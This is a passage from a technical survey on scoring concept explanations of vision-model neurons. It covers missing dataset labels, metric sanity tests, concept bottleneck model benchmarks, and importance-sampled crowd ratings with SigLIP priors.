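| COCO | 13.1% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators marked as "don't care", so not all of them are mistakes.

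These scores are rough guides because Penquitt and colleagues counted individual objects, while most label tables record whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. If annotators overlook one of five people in a photograph, its label for "person" is still correct, so image-level labels are probably more complete than the table suggests.

The share of objects missing from COCO's labels may also be higher than 13.1%. Penquitt and colleagues compared the old and new labels directly and found 16,219 missing objects, in addition to 36,781 that already had labels. That would put the missing share at about 31%. Part of the gap may come from crowds, which COCO sometimes labels as a group and the new annotators labelled one by one. Most of the missing objects were small or disputed. Only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class probability of at least 80% in the new annotations.

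Detectors' scores depended strongly on which labels Penquitt and colleagues used, but the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) got a different result in *RePOPE*, where they corrected POPE, a benchmark that asks vision-language models questions like "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels for 500 images. Two people rechecked these images and agreed on an answer for each question.

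| COCO's answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| no | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the errors here are extra labels. For example, COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. One ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

With the original answers, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 of 17 models, at 90.1%. With the corrected answers, it came tenth, at 91.3%, and Ovis2-4B moved from third place to first, at 94.2%. InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and Ovis2-4B to 46%. Labels that wrongly mark an object as present raise the score of a model that often answers "yes", and correcting them removes this advantage.

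The first ten models had been within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so small changes in their scores were enough to reorder them. Neuhaus and Hein also removed the ambiguous questions, which outnumbered the wrong answers, so corrections alone may not explain the new ranking. Still, two units with similar F1 scores could switch places in the same way if one of them responds to scooters as well as motorcycles.

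### Correcting a score for missing labels

Researchers can sometimes correct the score if they know how many labels are missing. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) studies data in which some positive examples are labelled and nothing else is. It shows that counting the unlabelled examples as negative makes any classifier that is better than chance look worse than it is.

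One score they correct is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen image without it. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled images contains the concept, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

They also estimate how many of the unlabelled images that activate the unit really contain the concept. If $t$ is the share of labelled concept images that activate the unit, and $u$ is the share of unlabelled images that do, the estimate is

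$$\text{share that contain the concept} = \frac{\alpha\, t}{u}$$

Suppose 500 of 50,000 images show an apple and annotators labelled 250 of them. The other 250 are among the 49,750 unlabelled images, so $\alpha$ is about 0.5%. The perfect apple unit is active on all labelled apples ($t = 1$) and on 0.5% of the unlabelled images ($u = \alpha$). The formula correctly gives 1, whereas counting the unlabelled images as apple-free would give 0.

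Finding $\alpha$ is difficult. A random sample of 1,000 unlabelled images would contain about five apples, but it could easily contain three or eight. Three would give an estimate of 0.6 for the perfect unit, and eight would give 1.6, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. Jain and colleagues instead use algorithms that estimate $\alpha$ from the data, and they report that the corrections worked well on 12 datasets in which they had hidden the labels.

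The formulas also assume that the labelled examples are typical of all positive ones. If annotators mostly missed small apples, the corrected score will be too high for a unit that responds only to large apples. For the unit that is active only on labelled apples, $u$ is 0 and the second formula divides by zero, which at least shows that something is wrong with the assumption.

### A concept that is not on the list

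An unlisted concept has no column at all, so there is no score to correct. Take a unit that is active only on flying birds, an example that Oikarinen and colleagues use. Suppose the probing dataset has 1,000 images. Birds appear in 100 of them, and in 40 the bird is flying. If "flying bird" is not on the list, the unit has to take another name:

| Possible name | Images with the concept | Of these, images that activate the unit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
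|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flying bird (not listed) | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bird | 100 | 40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| flying gull | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| sky | 300 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

(Recall is still the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision the share of concept images that activate the unit.)

The label "bird" scores highest, but it is too broad. Anyone who reads it will expect the unit to respond to a sparrow on a branch. If the list had no entry for "bird", the unit would be labeled a detector of flying gulls, which is too narrow. If both entries were missing, it would be labeled a sky detector. All three labels score above the 0.04 threshold that Network Dissection uses.

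If the list contained only furniture, the unit would probably not reach the threshold for any name. A study that counts named units would classify it as uninterpretable, even though two words describe it perfectly. If such a study reports that 30% of a network's units are interpretable, that figure holds only for the list it used.

A similar problem arises when a unit responds to two unrelated things, such as dogs and cars, but the method allows only single concepts. The method will label the unit "dog" or "car", and either label leaves out part of what activates it.

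An IoU of 0.40 for "bird" could have at least three causes. The unit may detect only flying birds, a concept that is not on the list. It may detect all birds, with 60% of the bird labels missing. Or it may be a poor bird detector that misses 60 of the 100 birds for no obvious reason. Missing labels would give a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1. The other two causes both give a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.40, so no score can separate them. Someone has to check whether the 60 birds that don't activate the unit are all perched.

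### Testing the scores themselves

A useful score should at least be lower for "bird" or "flying gull" than for "flying bird". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. They start with a neuron and the labels for the concept that describes it best, and then change the labels:

- In the **missing labels test**, they replace each 1 with a 0 with a probability of one half. The result imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
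- In the **extra labels test**, they keep every 1 and turn randomly chosen 0s into 1s until there are about twice as many. The result imitates an explanation that is too broad.

The score should fall after each change. A fall counts if it is more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes if it falls by that much for more than 90% of neurons.

They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. A score had to pass on both kinds. The table shows how often ten of the scores dropped on real neurons.

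| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, with the unit's activity as ground truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
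| AUC, with the labels as ground truth | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |

Only the first five of the 18 pass. Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without first subtracting each list's mean. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept varies.

Recall never falls in the extra labels test because every activating image that had a label still has one. Removing labels at random should leave precision unchanged on average. Most experiments used only one random draw per neuron, so precision fell by chance for about half the neurons.

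Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, is a poor measure because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and a unit detects it perfectly. If another 50 images are wrongly labelled with the concept, half of the labelled images don't contain it. Accuracy only drops from 100% to 99.9%, because the unit and the labels still agree that the concept is absent from 49,900 images. IoU ignores those images and drops from 1 to 0.5.

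AUC has the same weakness. If the unit's activity is the ground truth, AUC compares the labels of the 50 active images with those of the 49,950 inactive ones. Nearly all of the inactive images still have no label, so AUC falls by less than 0.001. In the simulations, accuracy and AUC passed both tests when the concept appeared in at least 1% of images and failed when it appeared in only 0.01%. This weakness matters for sparse autoencoder latents, which are often active on very few images.

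The choice of images can also make a good score fail. Some researchers save money by computing the correlation on a small sample in which half of the images strongly activate the unit and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 images of each kind, and the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test. If the extra labels affect 1% of images, a random set of 25 has a 78% chance of containing none of them.

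The extra labels test adds labels to images at random, whereas a real wrong explanation like "bird" covers birds. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real broader and narrower concepts from WordNet, and the same five scores passed. They call the results essentially identical, but some failing scores did noticeably better. For example, AUC fell for 52% of neurons with real broader concepts, compared with 17% with random labels. This may simply be because the real broader concepts added more labels, and larger additions are easier to detect.

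Passing is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks correct explanations above wrong ones, using neurons whose correct concept they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, cosine similarity came second, and IoU and F1 reached 0.81. But cosine similarity has a serious flaw. When they added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in a CBM, which doesn't change what the neurons detect, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores' results did not change.

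### Why a good score cannot detect missing labels

In these tests, the original labels are correct and the altered ones stand for a wrong explanation. The calculation is the same in the apple example, where the explanation is correct and the labels are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues find that removing a share $p$ of a perfect neuron's labels lowers its IoU to $1-p$ and its F1 to $(2-2p)/(2-p)$. Setting $p = 1-r$ gives the formulas for the apple unit.

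If annotators miss half of the apples, the score is calculated from the same two lists of numbers as if "apple" were too narrow an explanation. A score that passes the missing labels test must therefore penalise a perfect unit whose labels are incomplete.

Scores that fail the test can be less sensitive to missing labels. If the labels are the ground truth, the perfect apple unit gets an AUC of 0.9975 even when half of the apple labels are missing. But with complete labels, a unit that responds to all the apples and to half as many pears would get the same AUC for the explanation "apple". Every score has this trade-off, so someone still has to check a sample of the unlabeled images that activate the unit.

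### Forty concepts for 158 classes

CBM-Bench shows how an incomplete concept list affects a whole model. Alshami and colleagues trained six kinds of concept bottleneck model (CBM) on three datasets with concept labels. Three of the six kinds are hard CBMs, which pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final classifier, and the other three are soft CBMs, which pass continuous values. Task accuracy is how often the model names the correct class.

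| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, hard CBMs | Task accuracy, soft CBMs | Task accuracy without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 95–96% | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 98–99% | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 96–97% | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

The concept accuracies exclude one soft model, MCBM, on CUB and Pascal-Part. Its concept accuracy was only 72% and 77% on those datasets, respectively, yet it had the highest task accuracy on both.

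On PartImageNet, the hard CBMs predict about 98% of the concept labels correctly but predict the right class only 9–10% of the time. Better concept predictions would hardly help, because even a classifier that Alshami and colleagues trained on the true concept labels was right only about 12% of the time.

The main problem is that PartImageNet's concepts are too broad, not that there are too few of them. Eight well-chosen yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 158 classes its own. But PartImageNet's concepts are parts of 11 broad groups, such as "Quadruped Head", "Quadruped Tail" and "Car Body". They show that an animal has four legs and whether its tail is visible, but not whether it is a fox or a wolf. A classifier that knew only the group could do no better than guess the same class every time for each group, so it would be right for 11 of the 158 classes,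 or 7% of images if all classes were equally common. A classifier given the true concept labels does slightly better, probably because some parts are visible more often in some classes than in others.

The soft CBMs reach 71–75% with the same 40 concepts, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the concept labels don't contain. A fox and a wolf both have a quadruped's head, but a soft CBM can give the two heads slightly different scores, and the final classifier can learn to use that difference. Alshami and colleagues measured this leakage by comparing how much information about the class the predicted concepts and the true ones contain. They found almost no leakage in the hard CBMs and more in the soft ones. Giving the concept labels more weight during training reduced the leakage on PartImageNet.

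Someone who looked only at task accuracy would prefer the soft CBMs, even though an explanation like "quadruped head, quadruped body" can't account for their answers. The hard CBMs' explanations are more faithful, and the models' low accuracy shows that the concept list is incomplete.

### Why high concept accuracy is easy

A concept accuracy of 98% can overstate how well the models recognise parts, because few of PartImageNet's labels are positive. The training set has 20,457 images and 40 concepts, which makes 818,280 labels, and only 62,537 of them are positive according to the counts that Alshami and colleagues give for each concept. A model that always answered "absent" would be right 92.4% of the time overall, and 98.9% of the time for a rare concept like "Aeroplane Engine", which appears in 218 images.

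As with the bird species in CUB, a model can do even better by recognising an object's group and marking only that group's usual parts as present. For every quadruped, for example, it would mark the head, body and feet as present and the tail as absent. Judging by the counts, each image seems to show parts from only one group. If so, this strategy would be right for about 98.6% of the training cells without examining any parts, which is as good as the CBMs.

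The CBMs' accuracy is not evidence that they detect the parts, although they may. A fairer measure would compute IoU or F1 for each concept, using only images from the group that the concept belongs to. For "Quadruped Tail", it would test whether the model can distinguish the 2,202 images with a visible tail from the other quadruped images.

The same comparison makes MCBM's results look odd. Always answering "absent", without looking at the images, would be right for 91.3% of the labels in Pascal-Part's training set and about 80% of those in CUB. MCBM scores lower on both, with 77% on Pascal-Part and 72% on CUB.

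### Whether the evidence comes from the right place

If a CBM infers the parts from the kind of object, its evidence for "tail" need not come from the tail. To check this, Alshami and colleagues computed heat maps of the pixels that contribute to each concept prediction. They then measured how much of the heat falls inside the concept's mask:

$$\text{localisation score} = \frac{\text{positive heat inside the mask}}{\text{all positive heat in the image}}$$

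If the heat is spread evenly over the whole image, the score equals the share of the image that the mask covers. An average part covers 7.3% of the image in PartImageNet and 5.4% in Pascal-Part. The table shows the range of scores across the six models for three ways of computing the heat map.

| Dataset | Evenly spread heat | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
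| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On Pascal-Part, the models hardly score better than evenly spread heat would. The scores on CUB are higher, from 22% to 68%, but the mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for CUB are those of whole birds. The CUB scores therefore probably show only that the heat falls on the bird, not that the evidence for "red belly" comes from the belly.

The low scores may be partly due to the heat maps. Grad-CAM usually works on a grid of 7 by 7 cells for this kind of network, so each cell covers 2% of the image, while an average left eye in Pascal-Part covers 0.35%. Even a model that relied only on the eye would get a low score with Grad-CAM. But the other two methods produce much finer maps, and their scores are also low. The methods also rank the models differently. On Pascal-Part, the rankings from Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient have a correlation of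 −0.37. The scores are good evidence that localisation is poor in general, but not that one of these models is better than another.

Incomplete masks could lower the scores too. If all the heat falls on a car's two visible wheels and the annotator outlined only one, the score will be about 50%. But for a perfect model to score 17% on PartImageNet, the masks would have to leave out 83% of the heat, which is hard to believe of a dataset made for studying parts.

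Aysel and colleagues found similar problems with post-hoc CBMs on CUB. According to the labels, the concept that contributed most to a prediction was present in only 49% of test images, and in 55% of those that the model classified correctly. CUB also records the centre of each body part, so they checked whether the centre of the part named by a concept fell within the twelfth of the image where that concept's activation was highest. For the most important concept, it did in 13.3% of cases, compared with 8.3% expected for a randomly placed region of that size. When they enlarged the region to half of the image, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one photograph of a nuthatch, the heat map for "grey leg" covered the whole bird.

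## Asking people about a sample of images

Correlation and IoU can distinguish "bird" from "flying bird", but they need a label for every image in the probing dataset, which costs about \$600 per concept for ImageNet's validation set. A cheaper option is to have people label some of the images and estimate the score from their labels. The quality of the estimate depends on which images they label.

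### Studies that show only the top images

Most crowd studies have shown raters the images that activate a unit most strongly. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a method that uses CLIP to name neurons from a list of common English words. It showed three raters the ten most activating images for each neuron and asked how well the name matched them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) also used ten images and asked raters how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that a description fit most of them.

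Oikarinen and colleagues regard these group ratings as a less precise way of asking about each image separately. Both methods measure only recall, which doesn't penalise names that are too broad. If all ten images show dalmatians, raters have no reason to prefer "dalmatian" to "animal".

The top ten images can also misrepresent a label's recall, because a unit may respond less strongly to other things. One neuron in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, is active for both trains and invertebrates. If its top ten images all showed trains, raters would approve the label "train" without seeing any invertebrates. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues more generally that labelling units by their extreme activations misses valuable information about how they behave.

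*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (2024) checked names from CLIP-Dissect on a wider range of images. A neuron named "restaurants" exceeded 80% of its maximum activation on 55% of 140 restaurant images, but also on 59% of the other images. The name "bathroom" fit its neuron better, since that neuron passed the same threshold on 93% of bathroom images and 44% of the others.

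Even how the top images are chosen can favour one method over another. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* ranked images by a neuron's average activation across the image. It notes that ranking by the highest activation at any one position would probably have suited MILAN, a competing method, better.

### Choosing which images to show

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues instead aim to estimate the correlation, which also depends on images that don't activate the unit. The simplest choice, a random sample, usually misses rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them, in which case the correlation is undefined.

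Their solution is importance sampling, which deliberately picks some images more often than others and corrects for this afterwards. The correlation is the average over all images of the product

$$h_i = \frac{[a_k]_i - \mu(a_k)}{\sigma(a_k)} \cdot \frac{[c_t]_i - \mu(c_t)}{\sigma(c_t)}$$

For a rare concept, a few images have very large products and the rest have products close to zero. The estimate varies least from sample to sample if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its product, $|h_i|$. Nobody can calculate these products in advance, because they depend on the labels that the raters have yet to provide. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use a stand-in for the labels:

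1. They run the network on all 50,000 images to get the activations. They also run SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, to get a score for how likely each image is to contain the concept. The slow part of SigLIP's work takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor and serves every concept.
2. They calculate $h_i$ with SigLIP's scores in place of the labels, and turn its size into a selection probability $q_i$ for each image.
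3. They draw images with these probabilities and show them to raters.
4. They multiply each drawn image's contribution by $p_i/q_i$, where $p_i = 1/50{,}000$ is the probability it would have in a random draw.

Suppose 100 promising images share half of the selection probability and the other 49,900 share the rest. A sample of 90 would contain about 45 from each group. If 40 of the 45 promising images contain the concept and none of the others do, the concept appears in 44% of the sample. After reweighting, the estimate for the whole dataset is 40/45 of the 100 promising images, or about 89 images.

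The weights distinguish this method from the top-and-random samples that failed the extra labels test, which counted strongly activating images in full. With the weights, the estimate of how common the concept is will be correct on average even if SigLIP's scores are poor, as long as every image has some chance of being selected. The estimated correlation is only approximately unbiased, because calculating it also involves dividing by an estimated standard deviation.

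Poor scores do make the estimate less stable. If just one of the 45 ordinary images in the example turned out to contain the concept, the estimate would rise from 89 images to about 1,200. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the study, limits such jumps by spreading a fifth of the selection probability evenly over all images:

$$q_i = 0.8\,q_i^{\text{SigLIP}} + 0.2\,p_i$$

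No image can then have a weight above 5.

The 2025 version reports that importance sampling needs about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy, and the revised version reports about 13 times fewer. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* shows this for the 2,048 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50, using samples of 180 images and ImageNet's own labels in place of raters. The errors in the table are the average distance from the true correlation, as a share of that correlation. SigLIP's AUC is 0.5 for a concept it cannot recognise at all and 1 for one it recognises perfectly.

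| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Importance sampling helps a lot with concepts that SigLIP recognises well, but makes almost no difference for those it can't recognise. If no suitable model exists, researchers can select images by their activations alone, which works less well but much better than random sampling.

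### What rater errors do to a rare concept

Choosing better images doesn't make the raters more accurate. To measure rater error, Oikarinen and colleagues picked five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine people rate each of 300 images. 13% of the ratings were wrong when checked against ImageNet's labels.

With a 13% error rate, most of the images marked as containing a rare concept will not contain it. Suppose one person rates each of 50,000 images, 50 of which contain the concept. Raters will correctly mark 50 × 0.87, or about 44 images, and wrongly mark 49,950 × 0.13, or about 6,494. Fewer than 1% of the marked images will contain the concept.

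A majority vote among three independent raters, which is wrong 4.6% of the time, marks about 48 images correctly and about 2,313 wrongly, so 98% of the marks are still wrong. The revised study repeated the measurement with ten neurons and 600 images per neuron, and found a higher error rate of about 23%. The table shows how each rate would affect the score of a unit that detects the concept perfectly.

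| Raters per image | False marks, 13% error | Perfect unit's correlation | False marks, 23% error | Perfect unit's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,494 | 0.07 | 11,489 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2,313 | 0.14 | 6,712 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 148 | 0.50 | 1,747 | 0.16 |

At the higher rate, a vote among three people is about as bad as a single rating at the lower rate. Even with nine raters, a perfect unit has a correlation of only 0.16.

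These figures are based on the assumption that people are wrong equally often whether or not the concept is present, which is probably too pessimistic. At the false alarm rate from Krishna and colleagues' breakfast experiment, a majority vote among three people would produce only about 176 false marks.

The measured error rates may also overstate how often raters make mistakes on typical images. A rater who spots a lizard in a photograph that ImageNet labels only "flowerpot" is counted as wrong. *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges that the labels contain errors and ambiguities. Importance sampling also favours images that look as if they might contain the concept, such as salamanders for "lizard", and people probably make more mistakes on these than on random photographs.

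Importance sampling reduces the number of ordinary images that raters see, but it also gives more weight to each mistake on them. In the earlier example, a single rater with a 13% error rate would wrongly mark about 6 of the 45 ordinary images. Reweighting turns those 6 into an estimated 6,500 images, which is as bad as labelling the whole dataset with one rating per image.

### Combining ratings with a model's score

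A majority vote treats a "yes" for a lizard on a rock in the same way as a "yes" for a lizard in a photograph of a fire engine. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take account of how plausible the concept was before anyone rated the image. If $\pi$ is this prior probability, $\eta$ the error rate, and $y$ of $m$ raters say "yes", the probability that the image contains the concept is

$$P = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}\,(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

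The concept vector holds this probability rather than a yes or no. Oikarinen and colleagues try two priors. The uniform prior is the same for every image (0.01 in the 2025 version), so the labels depend only on the raters. The SigLIP prior is SigLIP's score for the image, limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

With two raters and a 13% error rate, the formula gives these results:

| Ratings | Uniform prior of 0.01 | SigLIP prior of 0.001 | SigLIP prior of 0.9 |
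|---|---|---|---|
| both yes | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.998 |
| one yes, one no | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| both no | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.17 |

When the two raters disagree, their answers cancel out and the label is the prior. Even when they agree, a confident SigLIP score can outweigh them. If SigLIP gives an image 0.999 and both raters say the concept is absent, the result is still 0.96. Two raters can never outweigh a score that high, because doing so takes four more people answering "absent" than "present".

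The SigLIP prior nevertheless brought the estimates closer to the true correlations. In the 2025 tests, it matched the accuracy of the other ways of combining ratings at about a fifth of the cost. The exact value of the uniform prior matters little, because changing it mostly rescales the labels, and correlation doesn't depend on scale.

The formula also assumes that every image and concept has the same error rate. The revised study tried a version that allowed some images to be harder than others. That version did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings are too few to estimate how hard an image is.

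### Five explanation methods compared

For the main study, Oikarinen and colleagues took 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They compared explanations from five methods:

- **Linear Explanations** normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. It chooses the concept from a list, using SigLIP's scores as labels.
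- **CLIP-Dissect** also chooses from a list, using CLIP.
- **INVERT** chooses the ImageNet class, or broader category, with the highest AUC.
- **Describe-and-Dissect**, the method from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, writes a description of the most activating images with the help of a language model.
- **MAIA** has a language model run experiments on the neuron.

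Two neural networks, 100 neurons and five methods make 1,000 explanations. For each one, two raters labelled the same 90 images. The ratings cost \$0.72 per explanation and \$720 in total. These are the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
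| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Averaged over all four, CLIP-Dissect was second, and the other three were close together. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five designed to explain a neuron's full range of activations. They think the two methods based on language models often gave overly specific descriptions because they focus on the strongest activations, and that the quality of these descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron. These two methods were also the slowest, and MAIA cost about \$181 to run on the 200 neurons. CLIP-Dissect can label all the neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 in about five minutes.

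All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the concept's presence accounts for only 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater errors explain part of this, but many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which a single concept can't cover. Explanations for a few neurons in ViT-B-16 did much better. The explanation for one neuron that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats had a correlation above 0.5.

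### How much of the ranking comes from SigLIP

This study uses SigLIP in nearly every step. Linear Explanations uses its scores to choose concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues used it to select the five methods from a longer list, to choose the images and to set one of the priors. A method that agrees with SigLIP could therefore have an unfair advantage.

The results with the uniform prior are the best check because those labels come only from people. The revised study, which cost \$2,160, is more informative here because it used 180 images and three raters per explanation.

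| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Without the SigLIP prior, Linear Explanations still ranks first on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B-16 shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008. With the uniform prior, *Beyond Top Activations* found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on either network ($p$ = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16). Linear Explanations' lead over the other three methods remained significant. MAIA falls from third to last on ViT-B-16 when the SigLIP prior is removed.

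The SigLIP prior multiplied the score of Linear Explanations on ViT-B-16 by 2.4, but that of Describe-and-Dissect by only 1.3. The larger increase could be legitimate, because correcting rater mistakes should help accurate explanations most. It could also occur because Linear Explanations chose its concepts using SigLIP's scores, so the prior favors them. Repeating the analysis with the newer SigLIP 2 gave a similar ranking, but the two models are too closely related for this to rule out the second explanation.

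In a separate test, *Beyond Top Activations* takes each class in a new dataset, finds the neuron whose explanation is closest in meaning to the class name, and measures how well that neuron detects the class. This test needs no raters and does not use SigLIP to judge the images. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three datasets, though on one it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. The test did not include MAIA. Together with the human ratings, these results are good evidence that Linear Explanations is better than INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, but only weak evidence that it is better than CLIP-Dissect.

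In the validation test with ten neurons, SigLIP's scores alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation with the uniform prior. The main studies collected only 180 and 540, so their results from human ratings alone are probably less accurate than SigLIP's scores for concepts as clear as those in the test. This may not hold for concepts that SigLIP recognises poorly.

### What the savings are compared with

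Oikarinen and colleagues say that their methods reduced the cost of the 2025 study from \$108,000 to \$720. The larger figure is an estimate of what a less efficient sample would cost for the same accuracy. It is 150 times \$720, which combines a 30-fold saving from importance sampling with a 5-fold saving from the SigLIP prior. Labelling every image would cost \$600,000, at \$600 for each of 1,000 explanations.

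On a 2025 workshop poster, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated this cost reduction at about 60-fold, from \$45,000 to \$800. Their revised study lowered the estimate to about 40-fold, from roughly \$90,000 to \$2,160, compared with random sampling and a majority vote.

The expected error has also risen. Based on the first five neurons, using 90 images and two raters would give an average error of about 16% of the true correlation under the uniform prior and 12% under the SigLIP prior. Based on the later ten, the errors would be 25% and 20% even with 180 images and three raters. Both tests used neurons with unusually clear concepts, so errors for ordinary explanations may be even larger. Errors in individual scores partly cancel out when averaged over 100 neurons, so the method is better suited to comparing explanation methods than to judging a single explanation.

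### Raters who don't know the concept

All the raters lived in the United States and had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but they had no special knowledge of the images. They might have to select every image with a "ground beetle", with a suggestion in the instructions to look the term up with an image search. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that relying on non-experts may favour simple explanations, because raters make more mistakes on specialised ones.

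*Beyond Top Activations* used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much raters agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 in the validation test, but only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16 in the main study. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten validation neurons, they reached 0.77, so more careful raters could improve the labels. But some of the disagreement in the main study came from the explanations, since MAIA sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything raters could look for in an image.

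The 23% error rate from the validation test is therefore probably too low for many of the explanations in the main study, which would make the formula give too much weight to the raters' answers.

### New ratings for every explanation

The label table from earlier sections is expensive, but researchers can reuse it. After paying \$600 for the "lizard" column, they can score "lizard" as an explanation for any unit in any network, as long as they keep the same images. By contrast, they choose the \$0.72 sample for one neuron and one explanation. If they change "lizard" to "reptile", raters have to answer a new question. If another neuron has the explanation "lizard", the old answers remain valid, but they cover images chosen for the first neuron's activations, so the second neuron usually needs a new sample.

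Sampling costs \$0.72 per explanation per unit, so a full column becomes cheaper only after about 830 units with the same explanation. Sampling is therefore a good way to compare a few finished explanations. It is much less practical for finding them, because trying 1,000 possible names for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 late neurons would require about \$1.5 million in ratings.

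## Using models to produce the concept labels

Human ratings are too expensive for a search through many candidate names, but a model can label every image for every name, given enough computing time. Researchers call these labels pseudo-labels.

*SAM 3* reports that Meta's model of the same name, which finds and outlines whatever a short phrase describes, takes 30 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, checking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for each of the 4,751 concepts from GPT-3 would take about 2,000 hours. At an assumed \$3 an hour for the processor, this would cost about \$6,000, compared with \$950,000 for one human rating for each image-concept pair.

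### Scores, masks and answers

CLIP's score for how well a phrase fits an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector $u$ and the phrase's vector $v$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

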